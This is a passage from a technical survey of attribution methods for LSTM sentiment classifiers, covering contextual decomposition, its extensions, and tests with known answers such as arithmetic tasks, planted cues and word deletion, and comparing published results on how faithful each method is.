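*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition (CD) to capture the joint effects that word scores miss. CD scores any run of consecutive words in an LSTM's input. It can score "not", "good" and "not good" separately, and the score of "not good" can differ from the sum of the other two.

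### Splitting the LSTM's state

CD repeats the LSTM's forward pass with one phrase singled out. At every step it writes the memory cell and the hidden state as sums of two parts:

$$c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The $\beta$ parts are meant to contain only what comes from the phrase, and the $\gamma$ parts contain everything that involves other words. The two always add up to the network's real state, so the prediction does not change.

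Weight matrices can multiply $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately, but activation functions mix them. Suppose the phrase contributes 2 to the input of a tanh and the rest of the sentence contributes −1, so that the output is tanh(1) = 0.762. If we add the phrase first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.964. If we add it second, it raises the output from −0.762 to 0.762, which is a change of 1.523. CD takes the average over both orderings:

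$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac12\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

The phrase gets 1.244 and the rest gets −0.482, which add up to 0.762. Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players, use the same averaging. A gate can contain up to four terms: the current word, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and a bias. Murdoch and colleagues average only over the orderings in which the bias comes first, because this improved their results. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) object that this gives the bias too large a share, since its contribution then doesn't depend on the other terms.

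CD writes each gate and signal as a sum of contributions, then multiplies out their products. Jumelet and colleagues count 15 cross-terms in one cell update, of which CD assigns 5 to the phrase. Those 5 are the products of two phrase contributions and the products of a phrase contribution and a bias. Every product that involves a word outside the phrase goes to $\gamma$, as does the product of two biases.

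In the earlier worked example, a forget gate of 0.5 multiplied a stored value of 0.4. Suppose the stored value came entirely from the phrase, the gate's bias alone would have set the gate to 0.6, and a later word outside the phrase lowered it by 0.1. The product is then

$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6 \times 0.4 + (-0.1)\times 0.4 = 0.24 - 0.04$$

CD assigns 0.24 to the phrase and −0.04 to $\gamma$. LRP, using the rule that gives gates no relevance, would assign the full 0.20 to the stored value. CD therefore separates the later word's effect on the gate from the phrase's score, while that LRP rule includes it.

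The separation is incomplete because Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate, which multiplies both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and depends partly on words outside the phrase. They found that splitting it did not improve the results.

After the last word, the phrase's score for class $c$ is $w_c^\top\beta_T$, on the same scale as the class score. Each phrase needs its own forward pass. A 20-word sentence has 210 phrases of consecutive words, so scoring all of them takes about ten times as long as scoring the individual words.

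### Interactions as differences between scores

The interaction between two parts $A$ and $B$ of a phrase is what remains of the phrase's score after subtracting theirs:

$$I(A,B) = s(AB) - s(A) - s(B)$$

If "not" scores −0.4, "good" scores 1.2 and "not good" scores −1.5 (made-up numbers), the two word scores add up to a mildly positive 0.8, so the interaction is −1.5 − 0.8 = −2.3. When CD scores either word separately, the cross-terms between them go to $\gamma$, so neither word's score includes them. The word scores therefore need not add up to the class score, even though $\beta$ and $\gamma$ do (apart from the output layer's bias).

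CD can distinguish the two made-up functions from the previous section, on which integrated gradients gave every input 0.5. For $a \times b$ with $a=b=1$ and no biases, CD gives each input 0 and the pair 1, an interaction of 1. For $\tanh(a+b)$ with $a=b=3$, it gives each input 0.5 and the pair 1, an interaction of 0. But these inputs also affect each other, since either one makes the other redundant. CD hides this because it averages over orderings, which splits the overlap evenly. It may therefore miss the redundancy between "gorgeous" and "charming" but detect a negation that works through a gate.

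Occlusion can also score a phrase, by setting all its embeddings to zero at once. On the same two functions, it gives interactions of −1 and 0.99, so even the sign of an interaction depends on the method.

### The experiments on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM with 168 hidden units on the two-class SST, where it reached 87.2% accuracy, and another on Yelp reviews, which reached 95.4%. They compared CD with Gradient × Input, integrated gradients, occlusion (which they call leave-one-out) and cell decomposition, an earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam that splits the LSTM's output into a sum of word contributions. They did not include LRP. They added the word scores to get a phrase score for the methods that only score words.

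Their test of word scores used logistic regression, a linear classifier that learns one coefficient per word and adds up the coefficients of the words in a review. They correlated each method's word scores with these coefficients, which they treated as a standard. The test of longer phrases used SST reviews in which human raters had given a phrase the opposite sentiment to the whole review. The phrase had to make up between one third and two thirds of the review. One example begins by praising an actress and ends by complaining about her choices. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. It is 0 if the positive phrases do not score higher and 1 if the two groups' scores do not overlap.

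| Method | Correlation, SST words | Correlation, Yelp words | Separation, opposed phrases in SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

CD did only slightly better than integrated gradients on SST words, and it did worse than the older cell decomposition on Yelp. To apply integrated gradients, Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores within each review, but they still had to discard about 6% of the Yelp reviews because of numerical problems.

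CD has a clearer lead on opposed phrases. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. Gradient × Input was the worst method on SST words but the second best here, so agreement with word coefficients does not seem to predict agreement with phrase labels.

Murdoch and colleagues also looked for the same conflict within phrases of at most five words. In "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review, the phrase is negative but "favorite" has a logistic-regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. To find more such cases, they used a logistic regression on short word sequences and kept strongly positive or negative phrases that contained a strong subphrase of the opposite sentiment. The distributions of scores for positive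 and negative subphrases were clearly different under CD but almost identical under each of the other methods.

Finally, they searched the SST training set for negations, using a list of eleven words such as "not", "never" and "lacks", and computed the interaction between each negation and the phrase it negated. CD's interactions for positive negations such as "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for negative ones such as "isn't very interesting", and both groups lay towards the extremes of all the interactions in short phrases. Occlusion separated the two groups less well, and they overlapped around zero. Since two rather different methods found the effect, this is reasonable evidence that the LSTM had learned to treat negation as more than a sum of words, but it is weaker evidence that CD measures the size of the effect correctly.

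The vector $\beta_T$ can also serve as a phrase embedding. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails". Li and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM got "never fails" wrong in "it never fails to engage us".

### Are coefficients and phrase labels a fair standard?

Arras and colleagues consider the comparison with logistic regression inadequate. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, has the same coefficient for "favorite" in every review, whereas an LSTM can use the word differently after "used to be". A faithful score should then differ from the coefficient, and the correlation test would penalise that difference. They raise the same objection to phrase labels, because raters judge a phrase without considering the rest of the sentence. An LSTM might have learned that praise before "but" usually precedes a complaint. A negative score for that praise would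 then be accurate, but the test on opposed phrases would count it as a mistake.

A coefficient doesn't isolate a word's own meaning either. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regressions on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories. The word "problems" predicted a positive review, presumably because satisfied customers wrote that they had no problems. "Fit" predicted a negative review of car parts, because buyers mainly mentioned fit when a part didn't fit. These coefficients summarise the contexts in which people use a word. If an LSTM treats "problems" as negative and reverses that sentiment after "no", CD could describe this correctly and still give "problems" a score with the opposite sign to its coefficient.

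The correlation test has some value as a rough check. The logistic regression reached 83.2% on SST, only four points below the LSTM, so the two models probably rely on much of the same evidence. A method whose scores had no relation to the regression's coefficients would be suspect. But the test can't show that a method with a correlation of 0.76 is more faithful than one with 0.72, because nobody knows what correlation a perfectly faithful method would have.

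The heat map of "used to be my favorite" has the same weakness. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) uses it as an example of researchers preferring a method because its scores match human understanding, so the heat map is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. CD had mixed results on tests that need no human labels. It failed on a subtraction task with a known answer, but nearly matched occlusion when Arras and colleagues deleted the most relevant words.

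One current alternative is to compare scores with the effects of changing the model. For example, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) removed or amplified internal features of GPT-2 Small, a transformer language model, and measured the change in its output on SST-2. In pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit, attribution scores detected inserted sentiment fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792 (0.5 is chance), but were close to chance for deletions, at 0.520. They conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace causal tests.

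### What should "favorite" score?

Suppose an LSTM has learned that "used to be" reverses the praise that follows it. Deleting "favorite" from a review that says "used to be my favorite" leaves "used to be my", which is probably close to neutral. The word therefore made the prediction for this review more negative, and a negative score correctly describes that effect. A positive score could also be correct if it describes the word's contribution before the context reversed it.

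The negative score fits the definition of a relevance score better, because it describes the word's effect on this particular prediction. But a user who sees a negative score for "favorite" cannot tell whether the network misinterpreted the word or correctly processed the whole construction. CD's positive score for "my favorite", together with a negative score for the full phrase, would distinguish these cases. CD therefore adds information, but the experiment does not show that the other methods were unfaithful, since they may have accurately measured something different.

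The score CD gives a phrase depends on how it assigns the cross-terms. Jumelet and colleagues argue that leaving out every interaction with outside words loses relevant information. They studied how an LSTM language model chooses a singular or plural verb. The correct form depends on the subject, but the words in between determine when the network should use the subject's number. Their generalised version assigns a product to the phrase if the phrase supplied the signal and an outside word influenced the gate, following the LRP rule of Arras and colleagues. In the worked example, this returns the −0.04 to the phrase and brings its score to 0.20, the same as LRP's. The two versions differ only in whether they measure a phrase's contribution before or after other words have gated it.

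For idioms, a contribution "before context" may not exist. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) uses CD's interactions to measure how much words depend on each other, and describes independent word meanings as a simplifying assumption central to CD.

### Agglomerative contextual decomposition

A user can't inspect 210 phrase scores for every sentence. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) addresses this with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds a tree of phrases. ACD starts with single words, then repeatedly selects the highest-ranking groups and proposes extending each by one neighbouring word, until it has covered the whole sentence. It ranks each proposal by the CD score of the longer phrase minus that of the shorter one. This difference includes the new word's own score, so a strongly emotional word can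 rank highly even if it doesn't interact with the shorter phrase.

They also changed the decomposition to work on deep image networks. They divided the bias in proportion to the sizes of the two contributions and set a ReLU's phrase part to $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$, without averaging over orderings.

In one SST sentence that the LSTM wrongly classified as positive, ACD correctly gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to a longer phrase about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary. The score became positive only when ACD joined the two phrases. This suggests that the LSTM processed each phrase correctly but combined them badly, a more specific diagnosis than word scores could provide.

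Singh and colleagues then asked eleven graduate students to identify the more accurate of two models from explanations of the models' predictions. The weaker SST model was a copy with 25% of its weights scrambled, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. On SST, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. The difference between these two was not significant, so the experiment did not show that ACD's tree helped with this task. Students also ranked ACD highest for making them trust the model, but trust is a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

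### Averaging over other contexts

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that CD's phrase scores still depend on the surrounding words. In the tanh example, a phrase that contributes 2 gets a score of 1.244 when the rest of the sentence contributes −1, but only 0.599 when the rest contributes +1. ACD has a similar problem, because the phrase's share of each bias depends on $\gamma$.

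They argue that an interaction is only meaningful if one measures each part independently of the other. Their solution replaces up to $N$ words on either side of the phrase with samples from a language model, then averages the effect of removing the phrase:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbf{x}}}\big[s(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - s(\hat{\mathbf{x}} \setminus p)\big]$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sentence with its sampled words, $s$ is the model's class score, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}} \setminus p$ is the same sentence without the phrase $p$. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies this to the whole model, while sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies it inside CD by averaging the phrase's part of each activation over the sampled contexts. The experiments used 20 samples and $N = 10$.

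Jin and colleagues tested these methods on SST-2 with an LSTM and with BERT. The table shows how each method's scores correlate with linear-model coefficients for words and with human ratings for phrases. "Direct feed" runs the model on the phrase alone, and "corpus average" averages over contexts from the data without using a language model.

| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
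|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| Direct feed | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.489 |
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.233 | 0.307 |
| ACD | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.305 | 0.370 |
| Corpus average | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.474 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.602 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.663 |

CD did slightly worse than occlusion on this LSTM, whereas Murdoch and colleagues found a large advantage for CD. This LSTM was smaller, with 128 hidden units and 82% accuracy. The implementation may matter too, because Arras and colleagues got consistently better results from CD after changing which words the released code counted as part of the phrase. Either way, CD's lead on word scores does not seem robust.

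SOC and SCD did much better than CD on BERT, but word correlation is biased towards them. It compares scores with linear coefficients, which summarise a word's effect across many sentences, and averaging over contexts brings a score closer to such a summary. The corpus average had the highest word correlation on the LSTM, and on a Yelp LSTM it reached 0.909, compared with 0.779 for SCD.

A more informative experiment used an LSTM that Jin and colleagues had trained on the usual data plus isolated words with inverted labels. This LSTM classified sentences as accurately as before, but direct feed's word correlation fell to −0.38 and its phrase correlation to 0.09. SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases. A network's output for the one-word review "favorite" may therefore be a poor guide to how it uses that word in a sentence, and a word's contribution "alone" can't simply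 be defined as the output for that word by itself.

Averaging gives "alone" a workable meaning, the word's typical effect across contexts. But "favorite" would then get nearly the same score in "used to be my favorite" and "still my favorite". Jin and colleagues accept that this is closer to a global explanation, which describes the model's general behaviour. The averaged score is useful for calculating an interaction, but as a relevance score for one prediction it omits the context that may have decided the outcome.

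### Phrases and interactions in transformers

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended CD to transformers, mainly to trace contributions between internal components. On three standard tasks, the method recovered the attention heads that researchers had identified by hand with an average AUROC of 97%. It ran in seconds, while an earlier method often took hours.

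Other recent methods measure interactions by masking parts of the input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) fits decision trees to a language model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. This reconstructed the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately. *TT-FSI* (2026) deals with an index whose scores best approximate the model's outputs on subsets of the input, for interactions up to a chosen size. The index's exact formula requires the model's output on every subset, which for a 20-word sentence means about a million runs. Both papers judge scores by how well they match the model's behaviour on incomplete inputs. This needs no human labels, but it is not quite the same as matching how the model processed the full sentence.

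## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

If a network reliably outputs the sum of two particular numbers in its input, it must be using those two numbers, so nobody has to judge by eye which inputs deserve relevance. In 2019, Arras and colleagues used this idea to test explanation methods. Other tests with known answers use real text, which is closer to sentiment analysis but makes it harder to be certain what the network must use.

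### Adding and subtracting two numbers

At each step of the arithmetic task, the network receives a vector with two entries, one of which is zero. At two random positions the number is in the first entry, and everywhere else it is in the second. A sequence of five steps, one per column, might look like this:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0 & 0.9 & 0 & 0.6 & 0\\
0.7 & 0 & 0.8 & 0 & 0.5
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The correct output is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for addition and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for subtraction. The network has to ignore the numbers in the bottom row. Ideal relevance scores would be 0.9 and 0.6 for addition, 0.9 and −0.6 for subtraction, and zero at the other three steps. Older versions of the task include separate markers that show which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues left these out because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get.

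Each network has a single LSTM unit and an output layer without a bias, so it has 17 parameters. Arras and colleagues trained the networks on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. About half of the addition runs and a third of the subtraction runs converged to a good solution. They kept 50 networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

Addition does not depend on order, so a network can solve it by summing the top row. For subtraction, it has to track which number came first, which an LSTM does through its gates. Order also matters for sentiment, so subtraction is the more relevant task. The table shows the average correlation, in percent, between each method's scores and the two numbers. A perfect method would get 100 and 100 on addition, and 100 and −100 on subtraction. The last column gives the two numbers' share of total relevance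 in the subtraction task.

| Method | Addition, first number | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4% |
| CD | 100.0 | 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3% |
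| LRP, half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3% |
| LRP, absolute | 7.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0% |

Four methods are nearly perfect on addition, but only Gradient × Input and the LRP rule that gives gates no relevance stay close to perfect on subtraction. Occlusion and CD do worse on subtraction than a method that always gives zero. The two scores should add up to the output, but for both methods the sum had a mean squared error of 0.05, compared with about 0.04 for always giving zero.

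Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because every training input contained two relevant numbers, so the network's output becomes unreliable when one is missing. For CD, they suspect that saturated gates make its linear approximation inaccurate. CD's definition may also contribute to its failure. The second number counts negatively only because another number came before it, and CD leaves such joint effects out of the score of a single input.

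### Whether the expected answer is the right one

Occlusion measures exactly how the output changes when an input is set to zero, so odd scores mean the network really does behave oddly on the altered sequence. Removing a relevant number does not fully explain this behaviour, because three quarters of occlusion's relevance fell on other steps, and occluding those steps leaves both relevant numbers in place.

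A likely reason is that an occluded step is the vector (0, 0), which never occurs in training. All numbers in the subtraction task lie between 0.5 and 1, so a gate could treat a positive number in the second entry as a signal to leave the memory unchanged. Setting that number to zero would remove the signal. In the addition task the numbers can be negative, and a gate that closes in response to 0.7 would tend to open in response to −0.7, so the network can't use them this way. That would explain why occlusion works on addition. This conjecture would be easy to test by replacing an irrelevant number with another irrelevant number instead of with zero.

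If the conjecture is right, the numbers in the bottom row serve as markers, and occlusion correctly detects that the network depends on them. Occlusion would still be a poor guide to how the network got 0.3 from 0.9 and 0.6. The task determines which outputs are correct for sequences like those in training, but not the mechanism that produces them or what happens on other sequences. The 50 subtraction networks all follow the same rule, yet the standard deviation across them was 39 percentage points for CD's correlation with the first number and 19 for occlusion's correlation with the second.

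Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the LSTMs' weights by hand so that their mechanism was known. One task is to detect whether a string contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily side by side. Hao built two networks for this task, one that counts letters and one that simulates a finite-state automaton. The string "aacb" qualifies because an "a" comes before the "b", so Hao expected relevance on both "a"s and the "b" but none on the "c". Across this and two other tasks, all five methods tested (occlusion, plain gradients, Gradient × Input, integrated gradients and LRP) produced some heat maps that Hao considered wrong. Gradient-based methods gave visibly different heat maps for nearly identical networks, and LRP sometimes gave only zeros because small values were lost to rounding.

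Some of these failures are open to dispute because, even when every weight is known, the right relevance scores depend on what one wants them to measure. The counting network counts each "b" that follows an "a". Erasing one "a" from "aacb" leaves the other, so the count does not change and occlusion should give neither "a" any relevance. Those zeros accurately describe the effect of removing either "a", just as they would for "gorgeous" and "charming" in the same review. In another of Hao's tasks, the network classifies whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s by comparing the score for "true" with a constant score for "false". All relevance scores for "false" are therefore zero, which is correct for that score but does not help explain why the network's output was "false".

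### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested networks of a more realistic size on real text. They shuffled the sentences of Yelp reviews, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and had networks classify each document as positive or negative. An explanation method scores a hit if the word it rates most relevant to the predicted class comes from a review of that class.

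Their other test uses grammar. A network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the answer depends on the subject, "link", although "editor" is closer to the verb. A method scores a hit if it gives the highest relevance to the subject.

The table shows the proportion of hits on both tests, counting only correct predictions in the agreement test. A GRU is a gated recurrent network without a separate memory cell. A CNN is a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns and has no recurrence. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on random snippets of up to six words.

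| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, CNN | Agreement, LSTM | Agreement, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
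| Cell decomposition | 0.92 | 0.79 | – | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

LRP ranked at or near the top for both kinds of recurrent network on both tests. On the CNN, its score equaled Gradient × Input's, as expected for a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLU and max pooling.

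Occluding one word at a time was barely better than chance on the Yelp LSTM, but averaging over all seven-word windows that contain the word raised the score to 0.93. When several words support the same class, removing one leaves the others in place. On agreement, where a single word usually determines the answer, the larger window did much worse. The best window therefore depends on how many words carry the evidence, which the user was hoping to learn from the explanation. LIMSSE did well on reviews, but on agreement it did only about as well as always choosing the word just before the verb, because its snippets are too short to connect a distant subject with its verb.

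Neither test has fully certain answers. A positive review can contain a harsh sentence and will almost certainly contain neutral ones, so a word from the "wrong" review may be what the network used. Random guessing scores about 0.7 on Yelp, which leaves little room to separate good methods from mediocre ones. In "few if any events in history are", the network could infer the plural from "few", and a method that correctly picked out "few" would be marked wrong. Poerner and colleagues accept that the absolute scores are unreliable but think comparisons between methods are still valid. That seems reasonable for large gaps such as 0.63 against 0.86. It is less convincing for gaps of a few points, because a more faithful method may lose more points to errors in the answer key.

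### Agreement in larger language models

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) extended the agreement test to larger models, including a three-layer LSTM. They replaced each model's output layer with one that predicts only number or gender, so that the scores would not reflect other reasons for choosing a particular verb. A method passes if the highest-scoring noun has the predicted number.

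On the LSTM, integrated gradients passed 82% of the number-agreement tests on newspaper sentences, SmoothGrad passed 78% and Gradient × Input only 45%. Random scores would pass about 53%. Gradient × Input dropped to 30% on sentences built from templates to include a distracting noun. The same method was almost perfect on one-unit subtraction networks and found the subject in 73% of cases on Poerner and colleagues' small LSTM. Ding and Koehn warn against generalizing results from small models to large ones, or even between configurations of the same architecture.

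They classify the agreement test as a measure of plausibility, since people decide which nouns ought to matter. To measure faithfulness, they changed nouns in ways that should not affect the model's reasoning, such as replacing "nun" with "woman" before a pronoun, and checked whether the scores stayed similar. On the template sentences, SmoothGrad passed the agreement test more often than integrated gradients for the LSTM (95% against 89%). But its scores before and after such swaps correlated at just under 0.5 on average, compared with about 0.7 for integrated gradients. The stability test in turn assumes that the model treats the two nouns alike.

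In one sentence with the subject "fact", a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the most relevance to another singular noun, "recovery". The methods may all be wrong, or the model may have used the wrong noun to get the right answer. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the reverse problem, in which people wrongly accept a heat map because it matches their expectations, when the network actually used unexpected features. Researchers can rule out both errors only by controlling what the network learns.

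### Planted cues

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues in the training data of sentiment classifiers. They invented tokens that never occur in real reviews, inserted them at random positions in copies of existing reviews, and labelled each copy according to the tokens. These copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. Real classifiers pick up similar shortcuts. For instance, when a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT models trained on IMDB reviews relied mostly on the rating rather than the rest of the text.

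They used three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** one token means "negative" and another means "positive".
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted some of the tokens into ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so that a token on its own did not predict the label.

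They then checked that the networks had learned the cues. On new reviews whose labels depended only on the cue, the bidirectional LSTMs averaged 99.95% accuracy and the BERT models 99.91%. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in these reviews could have revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed.

The table shows the proportion of planted tokens that each method ranked first on SST-2 for single tokens, or in the top two for the other cues. A random ranking would score below 0.1, since the reviews have about 20 words. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on copies of the review with random words masked.

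| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

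In the LSTM, every method finds a cue that is a single token, but none reliably finds a cue made of two tokens. On the longer IMDB reviews, Gradient × Input found only 35% of the tokens for the in-context cue. The ranking of methods also changes with the architecture. Gradient length, which orders words exactly as squared gradients do, typically finds only one token of a pair in the LSTM but is almost perfect on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy. They trained each model only once.

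They did not test LRP, occlusion or CD. The in-context cue would be an especially useful test of LRP because the network might use the context token only to open a gate, and the LRP rule that did best on arithmetic gives gates no relevance. The arithmetic task could not reveal this weakness because its ideal scores are zero for inputs that only control how the network treats other inputs.

A network may also ignore a planted cue if it can predict the labels from the original data alone. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an earlier image test that paired each kind of animal with its own background. A network trained on those images could classify them accurately from the animal alone, although the test's designers had assumed it must use the background. Zhou and colleagues therefore reassign labels at random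 before planting a cue, so that no network can do well without using it.

For text, they gave random labels to beer reviews and changed every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. A bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer, which computes a weighted average of the hidden states at all positions, reached over 97% accuracy. Because the labels were random, it can only have used the articles. These made up 7.9% of the words and received just 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

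This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as relevance scores for words, but it does not show that the weights misrepresent how the attention layer works. Before that layer acts, the LSTM may have copied information about an article into the hidden states of neighbouring words, and the layer could get the information by attending to those states.

Zhou and colleagues tested gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) only on images. None consistently put all the relevance on the planted region. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% of the relevance there when the region covered 40% of the image.

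### Inserting and deleting sentiment words

Xie and Al-Moubayed brought this approach closer to natural sentiment with 100 pairs of edited SST-2 sentences for GPT-2 Small. For insertions, they appended "it was" and a sentiment word to sentences that had no sentiment words. For deletions, they removed the sentiment word from sentences that had exactly one.

One test scored internal features instead of words. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of mostly inactive features, produced 32,768 features at one layer. For each pair of sentences, the right answers were the features that changed between the two, and these were mixed with randomly chosen others. The AUROC, which is the probability that a method ranks a changed feature above one of the others, was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

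Before interpreting these results, Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether the edits had affected the model by comparing its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The preference moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so the model's response to deletions was no weaker than its response to insertions. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

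The position of the edit might also explain part of the gap. They computed scores only at the last token of each sentence, which comes immediately after an inserted word but may be far from a deleted one. Their scores also explain a separate classifier trained on the features, with an accuracy of 76%, so a poor match with GPT-2's own behaviour does not necessarily mean that the attribution method failed. The result is a reason not to assume that a method good at finding present evidence can also detect missing evidence, but it provides little evidence about word scores in an LSTM.

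### From planted cues to ordinary reviews

Passing a planted-cue test shows that a method can find one kind of decisive cue in one kind of network. In an ordinary review, the evidence is usually weaker and spread over several words. In "it never fails to engage us", the size and sign of the score for "fails" matter more than whether the word ranks near the top. The hybrid-document test checks only the top word, and Bastings and colleagues check only the top one or two. The arithmetic task checks sizes and signs, but its networks have one unit, while the sentiment model of Li and colleagues has a hidden layer of 60.

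Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it, because a method that misses a cue that fully determines the label is unlikely to be reliable on subtler evidence in the same network. Arras and colleagues therefore call success on their task necessary but not sufficient. For occlusion, success may not even be necessary if the method fails on subtraction because the network handles zero vectors strangely. A sentiment model might handle a missing word better than those networks handled a missing number.

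Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train a model that must use known features and check that their chosen method finds them. For the sentence about "never" and "fails", a dry run might add an invented word to some training reviews and reverse the labels of those reviews. An accurate classifier would have to use that word, but only to reverse the effect of the other words. If a method gave the invented word no relevance, its score for "never" could not be trusted.

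## Deleting words in order of relevance

A deletion test needs no planted cue and no specially trained network. If relevance scores reflect what the classifier uses, deleting the highest-scoring words from an ordinary review should change the output more than deleting random words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every word of the original sentence for a target class.
2. Delete the word with the highest score (or the lowest), then the next, up to a fixed number.
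3. Run the classifier on each shortened sentence.
4. Compare the change in its output with the change after deleting the same number of random words.

Random deletion is the baseline because deleting any word may make a classifier do worse. Researchers normally score all the words from the complete sentence and don't rescore the remaining ones after each deletion, although "charming" may matter much more once "gorgeous" is deleted.

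### The first experiment on the sentiment LSTM

In 2017, Arras and colleagues ran this test on the bidirectional LSTM of Li and colleagues. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, deleted up to five words from each by setting their embeddings to zero, and tracked the model's five-class accuracy. They always computed relevance for the true class.

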